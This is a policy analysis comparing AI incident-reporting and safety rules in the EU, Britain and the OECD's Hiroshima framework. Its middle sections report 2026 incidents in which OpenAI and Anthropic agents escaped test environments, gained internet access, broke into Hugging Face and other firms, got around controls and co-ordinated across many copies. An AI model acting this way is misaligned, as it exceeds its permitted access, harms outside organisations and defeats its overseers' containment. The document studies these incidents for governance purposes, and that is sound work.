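Scoring the reports could put more pressure on companies. But when researchers presented a draft scoring system at a meeting in Tokyo in June 2025, several participants strongly objected, according to the guest post *The HAIP Reporting Framework: Feedback on a quiet revolution in AI transparency*. They feared that simple rankings would discourage companies from taking part and reward them for looking good. The objection is reasonable, even though companies benefit from avoiding scores, because as long as nobody checks the answers, a company that admits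 a weakness would score lower than one that hides it.

As a better first step, Bogen and colleagues suggest that organisations state which parts of a report an outside auditor has checked, when, and what the auditor found. Readers could then give more weight to the checked parts without anyone ranking the companies. Honesty would also do companies less harm, because a company with an audited weakness could at least show that the rest of its account was reliable.

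### Does reporting change behaviour?

There is some evidence that preparing a report helps the organisation that writes it. Researchers at the University of Tokyo interviewed 11 of the first 19 participants, and many said that agreeing on terms and responsibilities across departments was as valuable as the published report. The OECD's participants said much the same. This is plausible, because a company cannot easily report who handles incidents until it has assigned that responsibility.

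But all of these accounts come from organisations that chose to take part and may want to justify the effort. Better co-ordination is also only a first step towards safer products. Bogen and colleagues surveyed 110 people and asked those from participating organisations whether reporting had encouraged changes to internal policies. They describe such benefits but do not say how many organisations changed a policy. They found respondents through social media, mailing lists and similar channels, so any figure would not have been representative.

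A stronger test would compare organisations before and after they reported, and with similar organisations that never did. The second round of reports makes the before-and-after comparison possible in principle, but the questions have changed, so a company might report a new safeguard in 2026 only because version 2.0 has a new question about it. Researchers would also need evidence from outside the reports, such as audits or incident records, to tell whether practices had changed or only the wording.

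The framework probably has the most effect on smaller firms that have never written down how they manage AI risks. Leading developers already publish long documents on safety, and the framework gives them little reason to do anything new. Even among the 17 organisations on the task force that advised on the framework's design, fewer than half had filed a report when Bogen and colleagues counted.

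Governments could give companies a stronger reason to report. Bogen and colleagues propose that governments and large corporate customers take good reports into account when they choose suppliers or award funding. A developer that didn't report might then have less chance of winning a contract with a health ministry. Developers would also have more reason to exaggerate, so the ministry would need to check at least some of their answers before relying on them.

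## How each one learns of incidents, and what happened in 2026

EU law can require developers to report harm caused by their AI systems. The OECD learns of such harm from news articles, and the British government largely relies on developers to report it voluntarily. All three approaches faced a hard test in the summer of 2026, when AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped test environments and broke into other organisations' computers.

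### The duty to report in the EU

The AI Act defines a **serious incident**, in words that DLA Piper (2025) quotes, as an "incident or malfunctioning of an AI system" that directly or indirectly leads to one of four kinds of harm:

- a person's death, or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
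- serious harm to property or the environment

Providers of models with systemic risk must report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". Providers of high-risk systems have a separate duty to report to national authorities. That duty was to apply from August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025), but the Omnibus has since postponed it along with the other high-risk rules.

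The Code of Practice turns "without undue delay" into deadlines for the companies that sign it. Each deadline runs from when a company learns that its model was involved in an incident.

| Type of harm | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights | 5 days |
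| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days |

The company must then update the AI Office at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and send a final report within 60 days after that. The deadlines do not follow how serious the harm is, since a company has five times as long to report a death as to report a disrupted power grid. This is probably because officials can still limit the damage from a continuing disruption if they hear of it early.

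The Code lists cybersecurity breaches separately, but they are not one of the Act's four harms. A company that has not signed the Code, such as Meta, could argue that it need not report a breach unless the breach also caused one of those harms.

Companies may hesitate to report something that could lead to a fine. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that the Commission does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing, much as reporting a data breach does not automatically lead to a penalty. The Commission also wants providers to record relevant information before an incident happens, because logs and other traces can easily be lost or overwritten before the company notices it.

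### The OECD's monitor

The OECD defines an **AI incident** as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm, and an **AI hazard** as an event that could plausibly lead to such harm. A self-driving car hitting a cyclist is an incident, while the car stopping just short of the cyclist is a hazard.

The OECD's definition of an incident covers similar kinds of harm to the AI Act's, but its threshold is lower. The OECD can count any disruption of critical infrastructure as an incident, while the Act requires the disruption to be serious and irreversible. The OECD can use a low threshold because classifying something as an incident under its definition has no legal consequences.

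The observatory applies these definitions in its AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which groups news articles by event. AI software summarises each event, labels it an incident or a hazard and explains why. Each entry also lists the kinds of harm, the industries and the people or organisations affected. The observatory warns readers not to present the monitor's information as the official view of the OECD or its members.

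The monitor needs no co-operation from developers, so it can include companies that refuse to report anything. But it can only include events that journalists have written about. A break-in at a famous company will probably appear within days, while CV-sorting software that quietly rejects qualified applicants for years may never appear. A rise in the number of entries could mean that AI is causing more harm or that journalists are covering it more.

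### No general duty in Britain

British law does not require frontier developers to report AI incidents to the government. A company that loses personal data in an attack may have to tell the Information Commissioner, but that duty falls on the victim, who may not know that an AI agent was responsible. AISI can learn of incidents through its agreements with developers, and it finds some problems in its own tests.

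Voluntary reporting can work when a company wants to be open or expects the incident to become public anyway. It works less well when only the developer knows about the incident. Soon after the first of the summer's disclosures, Arnold and Llerena (2026) argued in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that the case showed a need for stronger requirements to share information.

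### What happened in the summer of 2026

On 16 July Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. The company had caught and contained the attack and reported it to law enforcement, but did not know who was responsible. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that the agent had carried out tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend. OpenAI said its models were behind the breach five days after Hugging Face's announcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

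According to OpenAI, as quoted by DW, the company was testing its models' hacking ability in an environment with limited internet access. The models used a lot of computing power to get open internet access "in pursuit of solving the evaluation problem". They then broke into Hugging Face to get material that would help with the test. The agents ran on two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful one that OpenAI had not released. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent.

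On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that some of its Claude models had hacked into the systems of three companies during cybersecurity tests.

AISI had an incident of its own in July, when agents it had deliberately given internet access in an evaluation acted against real people. SoftwareReviews' *Big 5 AI Vendor Roundup* (2026) names GPT-5.6 Sol as the model that went too far in "one UK test", probably this one.

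More cases came out later. On 11 September independent security researchers reported that OpenAI agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. OpenAI said its agents had used the site for harmless tasks and to fetch public information, and that it could not confirm they had tried to exploit security flaws. OpenAI agents had also used a German-language website as an improvised discussion forum.

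### When the Commission found out

Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face case from "a company blog post", as 高 reported in August. But Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* quotes a Commission official on 31 July saying that OpenAI and Anthropic had both informed the Commission privately before the incidents became public.

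The officials had an interest in seeming well informed, but their account of the Commission is more likely to be right. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* also states that OpenAI reported the case to the AI Office. Benifei may have been describing what members of Parliament knew, since the Commission had told the public nothing. In Soares's article of 30 July, the Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology firms, still called Europe's response "silent".

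Even if the officials' account is right, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI reported on time. The Code gives a signatory five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach once it knows its model was involved. If OpenAI found out only after Hugging Face's announcement on 16 July, it would have met the deadline by telling the Commission just before its own disclosure on 21 July. If its staff noticed the escape during the weekend of the attack, OpenAI may have missed the deadline.

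The later cases were less clear. On 18 September a Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had not filed a formal report on the RubyGems incident, although the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company. Euractiv suggested that OpenAI might be reading "serious incident" narrowly, and said the law is not entirely clear about how severe an incident has to be to count.

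News reports disagree about whether OpenAI reported the German website incident. Euractiv wrote that OpenAI had not reported that case either, but The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* quotes a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, referring to "the incident report". The quotation is the better evidence, and Euractiv may have been repeating an earlier article. If OpenAI did file a report, it reported an incident that had caused no damage, which does not fit a consistently narrow reading of the duty to report.

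The RubyGems case shows that any reporting duty is limited, because a company cannot report an incident it has not noticed or does not regard as serious. Outside researchers revealed the case about four months after it happened. In the week after their report, OpenAI disclosed other cases in which its models had taken unexpected actions, and announced an internal framework for reporting such cases faster.

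### Does the Act cover an escape during testing?

The Act exempts testing before a model goes on the market. Küsters therefore concludes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the most consequential AI security incident to date probably falls outside the reporting duty. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* that OpenAI did have to report the incident, but that developers may not have to report future ones.

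Herbosch has the better argument about this case because, as Digital SME Alliance's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* points out, GPT-5.6 Sol was already available in Europe, so OpenAI had duties for it, including incident reporting. The exemption for testing applies before a model goes on the market, so it would not help OpenAI to reply that the agents were part of an internal test and not the product it sells.

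For the unreleased model, the Commission would have to rely on weaker arguments, such as its view that a model's lifecycle begins with pre-training. It could also point to the exception for testing in real-world conditions, but OpenAI never meant to test anything on Hugging Face, and legislators probably wrote that exception for planned trials.

The harm also might not qualify. A court might not accept that a model-sharing platform is critical infrastructure, or that the disruption was irreversible. Property damage is a more plausible ground, but it would have to be serious. The case for reporting is stronger because OpenAI signed the Code, which lists serious cybersecurity breaches separately.

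If the next escape involves only an unreleased model, a company will have a much better argument that it doesn't have to report anything. This gap in the law is a problem because developers often test their newest models with safeguards off before releasing them.

The Commission may be able to avoid part of the dispute. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission would then ask whether the companies should have foreseen the escapes, rather than whether they reported them in time. It would still have to show that the duty to assess risks applies to internal tests, which legal experts questioned in October.

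Even a clear duty to report incidents would not compensate anyone harmed by them. Benifei and other members of the European Parliament want new liability rules because the Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute summarises their concern that neither the public nor European businesses are fully protected when AI companies' experiments cause harm.

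### How quickly the institutions responded

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July is a convenient starting point, although some officials knew earlier.

| Date | Days after OpenAI's disclosure | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 21 July | 0 | Date of the OECD monitor's first entry |
| 31 July | 10 | Commission officials say they are in talks with both companies |
| 7 September | 48 | The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, makes a statement to the British Parliament |
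| 9 October | 80 | News that the Commission has demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic |
| November | More than 100 | The Commission asks both companies for more details |
| 4 December | 136 | Bloomberg reports that the Commission is preparing formal investigations |

News of the Commission's demands came 68 days after it gained its enforcement powers. By then, the Commission had already sent general questions to many developers. dpa-AFX's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic* (2026) linked the later demands directly to the cyber-attacks.

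Both companies had already given the AI Office documents voluntarily. The Office judged these documents insufficient before sending its requests, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), which cites Euronews. Some of the delay therefore came from trying co-operation first, as the Commission prefers to do. The Office's legal powers meant it could insist on answers when the voluntary ones were not good enough.

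The EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, told the Act's Scientific Panel on 9 October that the first requests covered three topics, one of which was security, including whether companies run their models in environments the models cannot escape. Five days later she said in Dublin that the AI Office was also asking about external evaluation and about how companies monitor the use of their models. She repeatedly said at the Dublin summit that the Act was enough to deal with the risks of autonomous agents. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presented it as less certain that the Act covers models that escape from a test.

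Bloomberg reported that formal investigations could open in December or be delayed until January. On 6 December Stanciuc quoted a Commission spokesperson who said only that the Commission was "currently assessing the replies received from both OpenAI and Anthropic".

### The British statement

Britain's main public response was Narayan's statement of 7 September, which described what the incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI had in common. In each case people gave an agent a task and left it to work for hours or days with little or no supervision. Agents got around technical controls, reached real systems and tried to get people to do things the agents' operators had not intended, such as uploading malicious code. In one case hundreds of agents co-ordinated over several days.

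Narayan also listed circumstances that made the incidents more likely. Developers had misconfigured some test environments and set some tasks that agents could not complete as instructed. Some models had been told that they were in a simulation, and continued to act on that premise after they reached the real internet.

He said existing security practices and comprehensive monitoring would "almost certainly" have prevented the incidents. That is plausible for a misconfigured environment, but less certain for the agent that escaped through a previously unknown flaw. Monitoring may also be harder than he implied. Küsters points out that finding a problem in one agent's record is much easier than raising an alarm in time across millions of them. Narayan himself said every affected organisation had met its own country's cyber-security standards.

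The government had committed £115 million to two programmes, one on AI and biological security and the other to build its own ability to respond to incidents involving AI agents. The National Cyber Security Centre had published advice on using agents securely. None of this required a developer to tell the government about an incident. The following month ministers said they would consider near-miss reporting, but only as part of a law to protect essential services.

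Britain did have one advantage over the EU, because AISI had an incident of its own and could study the whole record of what its agents did without asking a company for it. After detecting the incident, AISI stopped the relevant work, investigated and published the results. It then limited its agents' internet access, strengthened the barriers around them and began moving to real-time monitoring. The incident was still embarrassing for the government, because its testing body had made the same mistakes as the companies.

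### Two entries for one break-in

The OECD's monitor recorded the Hugging Face case twice, a week apart. The OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) and the OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Testing Environment, Breach Hugging Face and Other Platforms* (2026) describe the same event differently:

| | Entry dated 21 July | Entry dated 28 July |
|---|---|---|
| Platforms breached | Hugging Face | Hugging Face and four others |
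| AI system | Models including GPT-5.6 Sol | ChatGPT, in the explanation of the label |
| Data | No customer data stolen | Agents took data |
| Main reason for calling it an incident | Disruption of critical infrastructure | A cybersecurity breach |
| Types of harm | Economic or property, reputational | The same, plus human or fundamental rights |

Some of the differences, such as the four further platforms, probably reflect new reporting. The accounts of the data may also be compatible, because the agents could have taken data that did not belong to customers. But naming ChatGPT is a mistake, since the agents were testing models inside OpenAI, not running the public chatbot. The mistake matters because a regulator would look at different duties for each.

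Someone who added up the monitor's entries would count the one attack twice, and a search for harm to fundamental rights would return only the second entry. The monitor is useful for discovering incidents and finding articles about them, but anyone comparing the number of incidents between months or countries should first check for duplicates.

On 4 December the observatory's blog published *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?*, by three outside experts whose views are their own. They mention escapes by agents from Google and Meta as well as OpenAI and Anthropic. The experts recommend reducing vulnerabilities, limiting how far harm can spread and keeping policies easy to change, because governments cannot reliably estimate how likely or severe such events will be. This advice could help a government prepare for the next incident, but it would not help anyone establish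 what happened in July.

### What outsiders cannot check

Almost all the public evidence on the OpenAI case comes from OpenAI and Hugging Face. Hugging Face disclosed more, according to Fortune's *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026). On 25 July Delangue asked OpenAI to release the details of the hack so others could study it, as ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reported. He later called for a legal duty to disclose the instructions that agents in such incidents were given and the steps they took.

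Küsters writes that technical findings presented at the Black Hat security conference in August showed many copies of the models sharing ways to break into systems, whereas early reports had often described a single rogue agent. A regulator that had relied on the first disclosure might have asked how one agent got out, but not how so many worked together.

The Commission has probably learned much more since then, but it has not published OpenAI's incident reports or either company's replies. So the public doesn't know how many incidents the companies have told the Commission about, when OpenAI's staff first realised that their models were responsible, or what either company has changed. It is also unclear how far the EU was affected. The November open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarised, said that AI systems had attacked European IT systems, while the Commission was still asking the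 companies where the EU had been affected.

Some of this secrecy is justified, because a full account could show attackers how to repeat the break-in, and companies might write less candid reports if competitors could read them. But the Commission could publish the number of reports it receives, how long each company took to file and what kinds of harm were involved, without revealing how any attack worked. Outsiders could then see whether companies are meeting the deadlines.

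## How far the requirements overlap and where they differ

The AI Act, AISI's testing and the OECD's Hiroshima reporting framework are all ways of finding out how dangerous AI models are and how their developers manage the risk. They differ most in what happens when a developer does not co-operate.

| | EU AI Act | AISI | Hiroshima reporting framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Binding law, with a voluntary Code of Practice | None | None |
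| What triggers involvement | More than 10^25 FLOP of training compute, or designation by the Commission | AISI's interest in a model and, before release, the developer's consent | The organisation's own decision to report |
| Who judges the risk | The developer, but the AI Office can challenge its judgement | AISI tests the model; the developer decides whether to release it | The organisation |
| Who sees the evidence | The AI Office and, in part, firms that build on the model | AISI, the developer and some government agencies | Anyone, but only what the organisation chooses to write |
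| What is public | A training-data summary, and summaries of safety documents where necessary | Whatever AISI publishes | The whole report |
| What happens on refusal | A fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; possibly restriction or recall | No penalty; AISI can test the model after release | No penalty |

The three are most alike in that the developer normally decides whether its model is safe enough to release. This is common elsewhere too. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) found 136 provisions on testing AI or checking claims about it, 90 of which allowed or required self-assessment.

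### One model released in the EU and Britain

Suppose an American developer trains a model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, its first above the EU threshold, and wants to release it in the EU and Britain on 1 June 2027. The developer has signed the Code of Practice. On 4 January it learns that the training run will cross the threshold, and it notifies the Commission two weeks later, on the last permitted day. The dates below ignore public holidays and assume that the rules of December 2026 still apply.

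| Date | Step | Status | Where the evidence can serve again |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 January | Notify the Commission, with an estimate of training compute | Required by the Act | Technical documentation |
| By 15 February | Approve a safety framework, and send it to the AI Office within five business days | Required of signatories | Hiroshima report |
| Spring | Agree on access with AISI | Voluntary | – |
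| From about 3 May | Give independent evaluators access for 20 business days | Outside testing required of signatories; length recommended | Model report; Hiroshima report, in outline |
| Late May | Let AISI test the model | Voluntary | Model report, if AISI agrees |
| Before 1 June | Appoint an EU representative, adopt a copyright policy and prepare the technical documentation | Required by the Act | Model report; Hiroshima report, in outline |
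| By 1 June | Publish the training-data summary | Required by the Act | Hiroshima report |
| By 1 June | Send the AI Office a model report, or an interim one | Required of signatories | Hiroshima report, in outline |
| By 22 June | Send the full model report, if the first was interim | Required of signatories | Hiroshima report, in outline |
| Any time | Publish a Hiroshima report | Voluntary | – |
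| By 1 December | Update the model report | Required of signatories | Next Hiroshima report |

The developer does not have to file anything with AISI, although general British law, such as data protection, still applies. In this example, AISI could test the model in May, before the AI Office sees it, even though only the AI Office has legal powers. The AI Office might not have the full evidence until three weeks after release.

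The safety framework and the evaluation results are the most reusable documents. A developer can shorten its confidential model report into a public Hiroshima report, but it mostly can't do the reverse, because a Hiroshima report would lack the test samples and technical detail the AI Office needs. AISI's work involves less duplication because the institute designs and runs its own tests.

A company with its EU documents ready should need little extra work to write a Hiroshima report. The OECD estimated that the first version took three to four hours, depending on what information was available. That is optimistic for a 60-page report like Microsoft's, but a short one could come close. Companies also reuse the Act's categories. Data Privacy and AI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), for example, uses the Act's classes to explain how the organisation classifies risks,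 starting with whether a system involves a banned practice.

Refusing to sign the Code might not save the developer work. Kodama and Chen (2026), in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, quote Commission guidelines that suggest non-signatories compare their own measures with the Code's and warn that they may receive more requests for information and access to their models.

The same model might bring the developer no comparable duties at home. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, covers developers that have trained or begun training a model with at least 10^26 FLOP, more than three times the amount in this example. If the developer later reached that threshold and had annual revenue above $500 million, it would have to publish a safety framework. Stelling and colleagues' account of the two laws suggests that it could base this framework on the document it gives the AI Office. California can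 also fine large developers up to $1 million each time they fail to follow their own frameworks.

### How much of the Hiroshima framework EU rules cover

In June 2026 the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA), a French AI safety organisation, compared version 2.0 of the Hiroshima framework with the AI Act and the Code. According to the OECD's *Bridging frameworks*, a guest post on the observatory's blog, 80% of the framework's questions refer to requirements that EU rules cover, "with 58% of these having strong or partial alignment". If "these" means the questions in the 80%, the share of all questions that align is:

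0.80 × 0.58 = 0.464, or about 46%

About 46 of every 100 questions would then align at least partly with EU rules, 34 would concern something the rules cover without aligning at all, and 20 would fall outside the rules. If CeSIA meant 58% of all questions, the first two numbers would be 58 and 22, but 46 seems more likely from the wording.

Even 46% may overstate how easy reuse is, because it combines strong and partial alignment. A question about who handles incidents might count as partly aligned because the Code requires incident reports, but a company could not answer it by copying one of those reports. The percentage also measures how far EU rules cover the Hiroshima questions, not how much EU paperwork a Hiroshima report could replace, which is probably a much smaller share.

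The same team did the mapping and wrote the post that reports it, so the post does not independently confirm the result. The post encourages companies to reuse their EU evidence, and a high overlap supports that advice. Deciding what counts as "partial" takes judgement, so another team could reach a different figure from the same texts. The result is enough to show that the two sets of questions cover much of the same subject matter, but not to estimate how many hours a company would save.

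### What comparative studies found

Three studies from 2026 help place the EU and Britain among other jurisdictions: the work by Schwab and colleagues; *Toward a Federal Framework*, by CSIS, a think tank in Washington; and *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026*, by the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing.

| Study | Sample | Method | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
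| Schwab and colleagues | 101 laws, guidelines, strategies and bills in 20 jurisdictions without a frontier developer, including the EU and Britain | Coded each relevant provision in four areas, and recorded where a search found none | 382 provisions, of which 22% are binding |
| CSIS | Nine frameworks: six US state bills, the EU Code's safety chapter, a set of company commitments and a proposal by Anthropic | Compared the measures and the scope of each | Broad agreement on measures, disagreement on which models and risks to cover |
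| World Internet Conference | 24 countries | Assessed public information against 22 indicators in six groups | Most countries stronger on institutions than on testing and verification |

Schwab and colleagues coded provisions on risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting. An AI model helped find and code most of the provisions, and researchers checked each one against the original text. Schwab and colleagues conclude that the 20 jurisdictions agree on the form of governance but "diverge on force". Most address similar subjects, but ten have no binding provision of their own on general-purpose AI.

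CSIS found four measures in all nine frameworks: writing a safety framework, publishing it, assessing risks and reducing them. That finding overstates the agreement on publication, because the EU Code requires publishing only summaries, and not in every case. Six of the nine frameworks are similar American state bills, including one that California's governor vetoed. Their agreement is weaker evidence of an international consensus than agreement among six separate national laws would be.

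The World Internet Conference found that fewer than 30% of the 24 countries it studied had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. Schwab and colleagues found that ten of their 20 jurisdictions had no reporting duty of their own. The two studies used different samples and methods, so their agreement is useful evidence of this gap. The conference lists contributors from Chinese developers such as Alibaba and Baidu, as well as foreign academics, and warns against reading its results as a ranking.

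None of these samples was random. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026), which compares eight jurisdictions including the EU and Britain, states that its choice of jurisdictions cannot show how common a policy is worldwide. Schwab and colleagues also built their categories partly from the AI Act and the work of the OECD and G7. They acknowledge that this helps explain why the EU covers the categories most completely.

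Binding evaluation duties on model developers are rare, but the paper is inconsistent about whether South Korea imposes one. The abstract says that no jurisdiction outside the EU does, while the detailed findings identify such a duty in Korean law. The findings are more reliable here because they cite the article of the law.

### Aims, legal form, technical content and timing

The aims are fairly similar. The EU's Code and AISI's research both deal with weapons, cyber-attacks, loss of control and the manipulation of people. The G7 code behind the Hiroshima framework "aligns closely with existing policies across G7 members", according to *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*. The main differences concern wider social harms. EU law protects fundamental rights, while the British government has excluded bias from AISI's work. The current American state bills that CSIS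 studied define catastrophic risk much more narrowly, with thresholds of 50 to 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

The requirements differ far more in legal form. Schwab and colleagues counted 44 British provisions, one of the largest totals in their study. The 12 binding ones are all in laws on online safety and crime, and none places a duty on the provider of a general-purpose model. Eleven jurisdictions in the study have a body that evaluates AI, but only the EU's AI Office can act on its findings.

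Schwab and colleagues found human uplift studies, for example, in only two documents, the EU Code and AISI's description of its own methods. The technical idea is the same in both, but only the AI Office could respond to a worrying result with enforceable demands.

The technical rules also differ. South Korea sets its compute threshold at 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU's, and adds two conditions, on how advanced the model is and how severe its risks are. The model in the worked example therefore counts as posing systemic risk under EU law but falls outside the Korean category.

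The definitions of an incident differ just as much. If someone steals a model's weights and nobody is hurt, a signatory to the EU Code must tell the AI Office within five days. California's definition, as *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) quotes it, covers stolen weights only if the theft results in death or injury. But California requires a report, even if nobody is harmed, when a model deceives its developer to escape controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Under the EU Code, the developer would more probably report a near miss of this kind in an updated model report, and only if it thought the incident seriously weakened the case for the model's safety.

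California also covers the risks of developers using their own models internally more clearly than the EU does. Large developers must send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from this use, normally every three months. Lawyers still disagree about how far the EU AI Act applies to internal testing.

The requirements differ in timing, though this may not last. The Commission has been able to enforce its rules on models since August 2026, New York's frontier AI law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Britain has set no date for a law. Britain could turn out to be just slower if Parliament legislates later, but ministers currently reject compulsory testing, so the difference is mainly in legal form rather than timing.

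On this evidence, legal form is the largest of the four differences between the EU, Britain and the OECD. The EU and California both have binding laws, so they differ more in technical content than in legal form.

### Does divergence do more harm than good?

Different rules can make companies do the same work several times. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by experts at the governor's request, recommended aligning standards across jurisdictions to reduce this burden. Paula Goldman of Salesforce, writing on the OECD's blog, called fragmentation "the real threat" and complained that governments define risk and transparency differently. Salesforce has a commercial interest in simpler rules, but its complaint is plausible because it sells in dozens of countries.

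The worked example suggests that the difference between EU and British requirements does not account for most of the developer's cost. The developer does nearly all the compulsory paperwork for the EU, and AISI adds tests only if the developer agrees. If Britain copied the EU's rules exactly, the developer would have no less to do. Schwab and colleagues also cite an argument that companies can cheaply prepare different documents for different markets, because the main expense is building the model, which stays the same.

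Compliance takes more work when several governments impose similar duties with different details. After one serious cyber incident, a developer might have five days to report to the AI Office, 15 days in California and, from January 2027, 72 hours in New York. Its lawyers would first have to check whether the incident met each jurisdiction's definition while its engineers were trying to contain the damage.

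Governments can reduce this duplication without adopting the same law. California, New York and Illinois let developers meet some state duties by complying with equivalent federal standards, if the federal government adopts any (Morrison Foerster, *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws*, 2026). The OECD has proposed 29 criteria for what an incident report should contain. A common form based on these criteria would help companies even if every government kept its own deadline.

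Gaps are a more serious problem than duplicated work. As of May 2026, only the EU and California had mandatory AI-specific incident reporting, according to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), although Schwab and colleagues also found a binding duty for courts in Brazil. Most AI in use around the world was outside any such system. Harmonising the rules would not necessarily close the gaps. If the EU raised its threshold to match California's, neither would cover the model in the worked example.

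The case for divergence is that governments can try different rules and copy the ones that work. CSIS describes American states as "laboratories of democracy". California and New York dropped compulsory outside evaluation from their bills, while Illinois kept it. In a few years, researchers could check whether developers covered by the Illinois law find more problems before release. This will be difficult because the same companies operate in all three states and may use one procedure everywhere.

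Specialisation has clearer benefits, but only if the institutions share information. If AISI found a dangerous ability in a model and published the result or shared it with the AI Office, the Commission could use it as a reason to investigate that model in the EU.

There is therefore a stronger case for different institutions than for different definitions. No one seems to benefit when two laws give the same theft different names and deadlines, except in a short experiment whose results someone studies.

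### What legal texts cannot show about safety

Schwab and colleagues coded only what documents require, and they found that what companies and officials do can be very different. Japan has no binding law in their data, but an expert told them that companies take a ministry's guidance to mean "obey". In the United Arab Emirates, a bank could lose its licence for ignoring the central bank's non-binding guidance on AI. The difference in legal form between the EU and Britain may likewise matter less in practice than on paper, as long as developers keep giving AISI their models.

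A well-drafted rule may also fail in practice. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) reports that no earlier work had checked whether the criteria for escalating AI incidents work reliably on real cases. Even with a definition that looks precise, a company may be unsure in the first hours after an AI agent escapes whether it has to call a regulator.

Incident counts would not show which approach is safer. The EU requires some reports and Britain mostly does not, so the EU could record more incidents simply because more are reported there. The leading developers also sell much the same models in both places. If the AI Office made a developer add a safeguard, British users would probably get it too, so comparing harm in the EU and Britain would show little difference even though the law had worked.

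## Whether rules made in one place spread to others

An EU rule can take effect in practice in Britain without a vote in Parliament if developers apply it to their products everywhere. Rules also spread when legislators copy another body's wording or a government sets up an institution modelled on one abroad. So far, definitions and testing institutes have spread further than legal duties and penalties.

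### How one definition travelled

The OECD's definition of an AI system is the clearest case of copying. Small changes in the wording make its path easy to follow:

| Text | Objectives | How the system produces outputs | Outputs named |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD, 2019 | Set by humans | Makes them | Predictions, recommendations, decisions |
| US National AI Initiative Act of 2020 | Set by humans | Makes them | Predictions, recommendations, decisions |
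| Commission's proposal for the AI Act, 2021 | Set by humans | Generates them, using techniques on a list | Content, predictions, recommendations, decisions |
| OECD, 2023 | Explicit or implicit | Infers how from its input | Predictions, content, recommendations, decisions |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | Explicit or implicit | Infers how from its input | Predictions, content, recommendations, decisions |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act, 2024 | Given | Infers them | Predictions, recommendations, decisions |
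| California's SB 53, 2025 | Explicit or implicit | Infers how from its input | None |

The US Congress adopted the OECD's 2019 definition of AI almost word for word. The European Commission also started from it but limited AI to software built with listed techniques, such as machine learning and statistical methods. EU legislators later dropped the list and used the OECD's revised wording to make international convergence easier, according to a recital in the AI Act.

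The EU may also have influenced the OECD's definition of AI. The Commission's proposal listed "content" as an output of AI systems two years before the OECD's definition did, although the release of ChatGPT would have been reason enough for the OECD to add it.

Shared wording saves companies some work, because one inventory of AI systems can serve several laws. But California applies the OECD's wording to an AI model, while the OECD and the EU apply it to a system, so similar words can cover different things. The consequences differ far more, because American law uses the 2019 definition to support a research programme, while the EU uses a similar one to help decide who can face a fine.

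The OECD's principles have spread just as loosely. The OECD's *From dialogue to delivery*, written by staff who ran workshops with Southeast Asian governments, reports that the challenge there has shifted from defining principles to making them work. Singapore has done this with existing laws, voluntary guidance and testing tools. A country can therefore follow the OECD's principles closely without passing anything like the AI Act.

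### The Brussels effect

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, coined the term **Brussels effect** in 2012 for the EU's ability to set rules for companies worldwide without other countries' agreement. She argues that it depends on five conditions:

- **Market size.** The EU market must be too valuable for companies to give up.
- **Regulatory capacity.** The EU must have the expertise and authority to enforce its rules.
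- **Strict rules.** The EU's rules must be stricter than others, so that a company that meets them can usually sell elsewhere too.
- **Inelastic targets.** The rules must apply to something that cannot easily move away. A factory can relocate, but Europe's consumers stay where they are.
- **Indivisibility.** Making one version for the whole world must be cheaper or easier than making a separate one for Europe.

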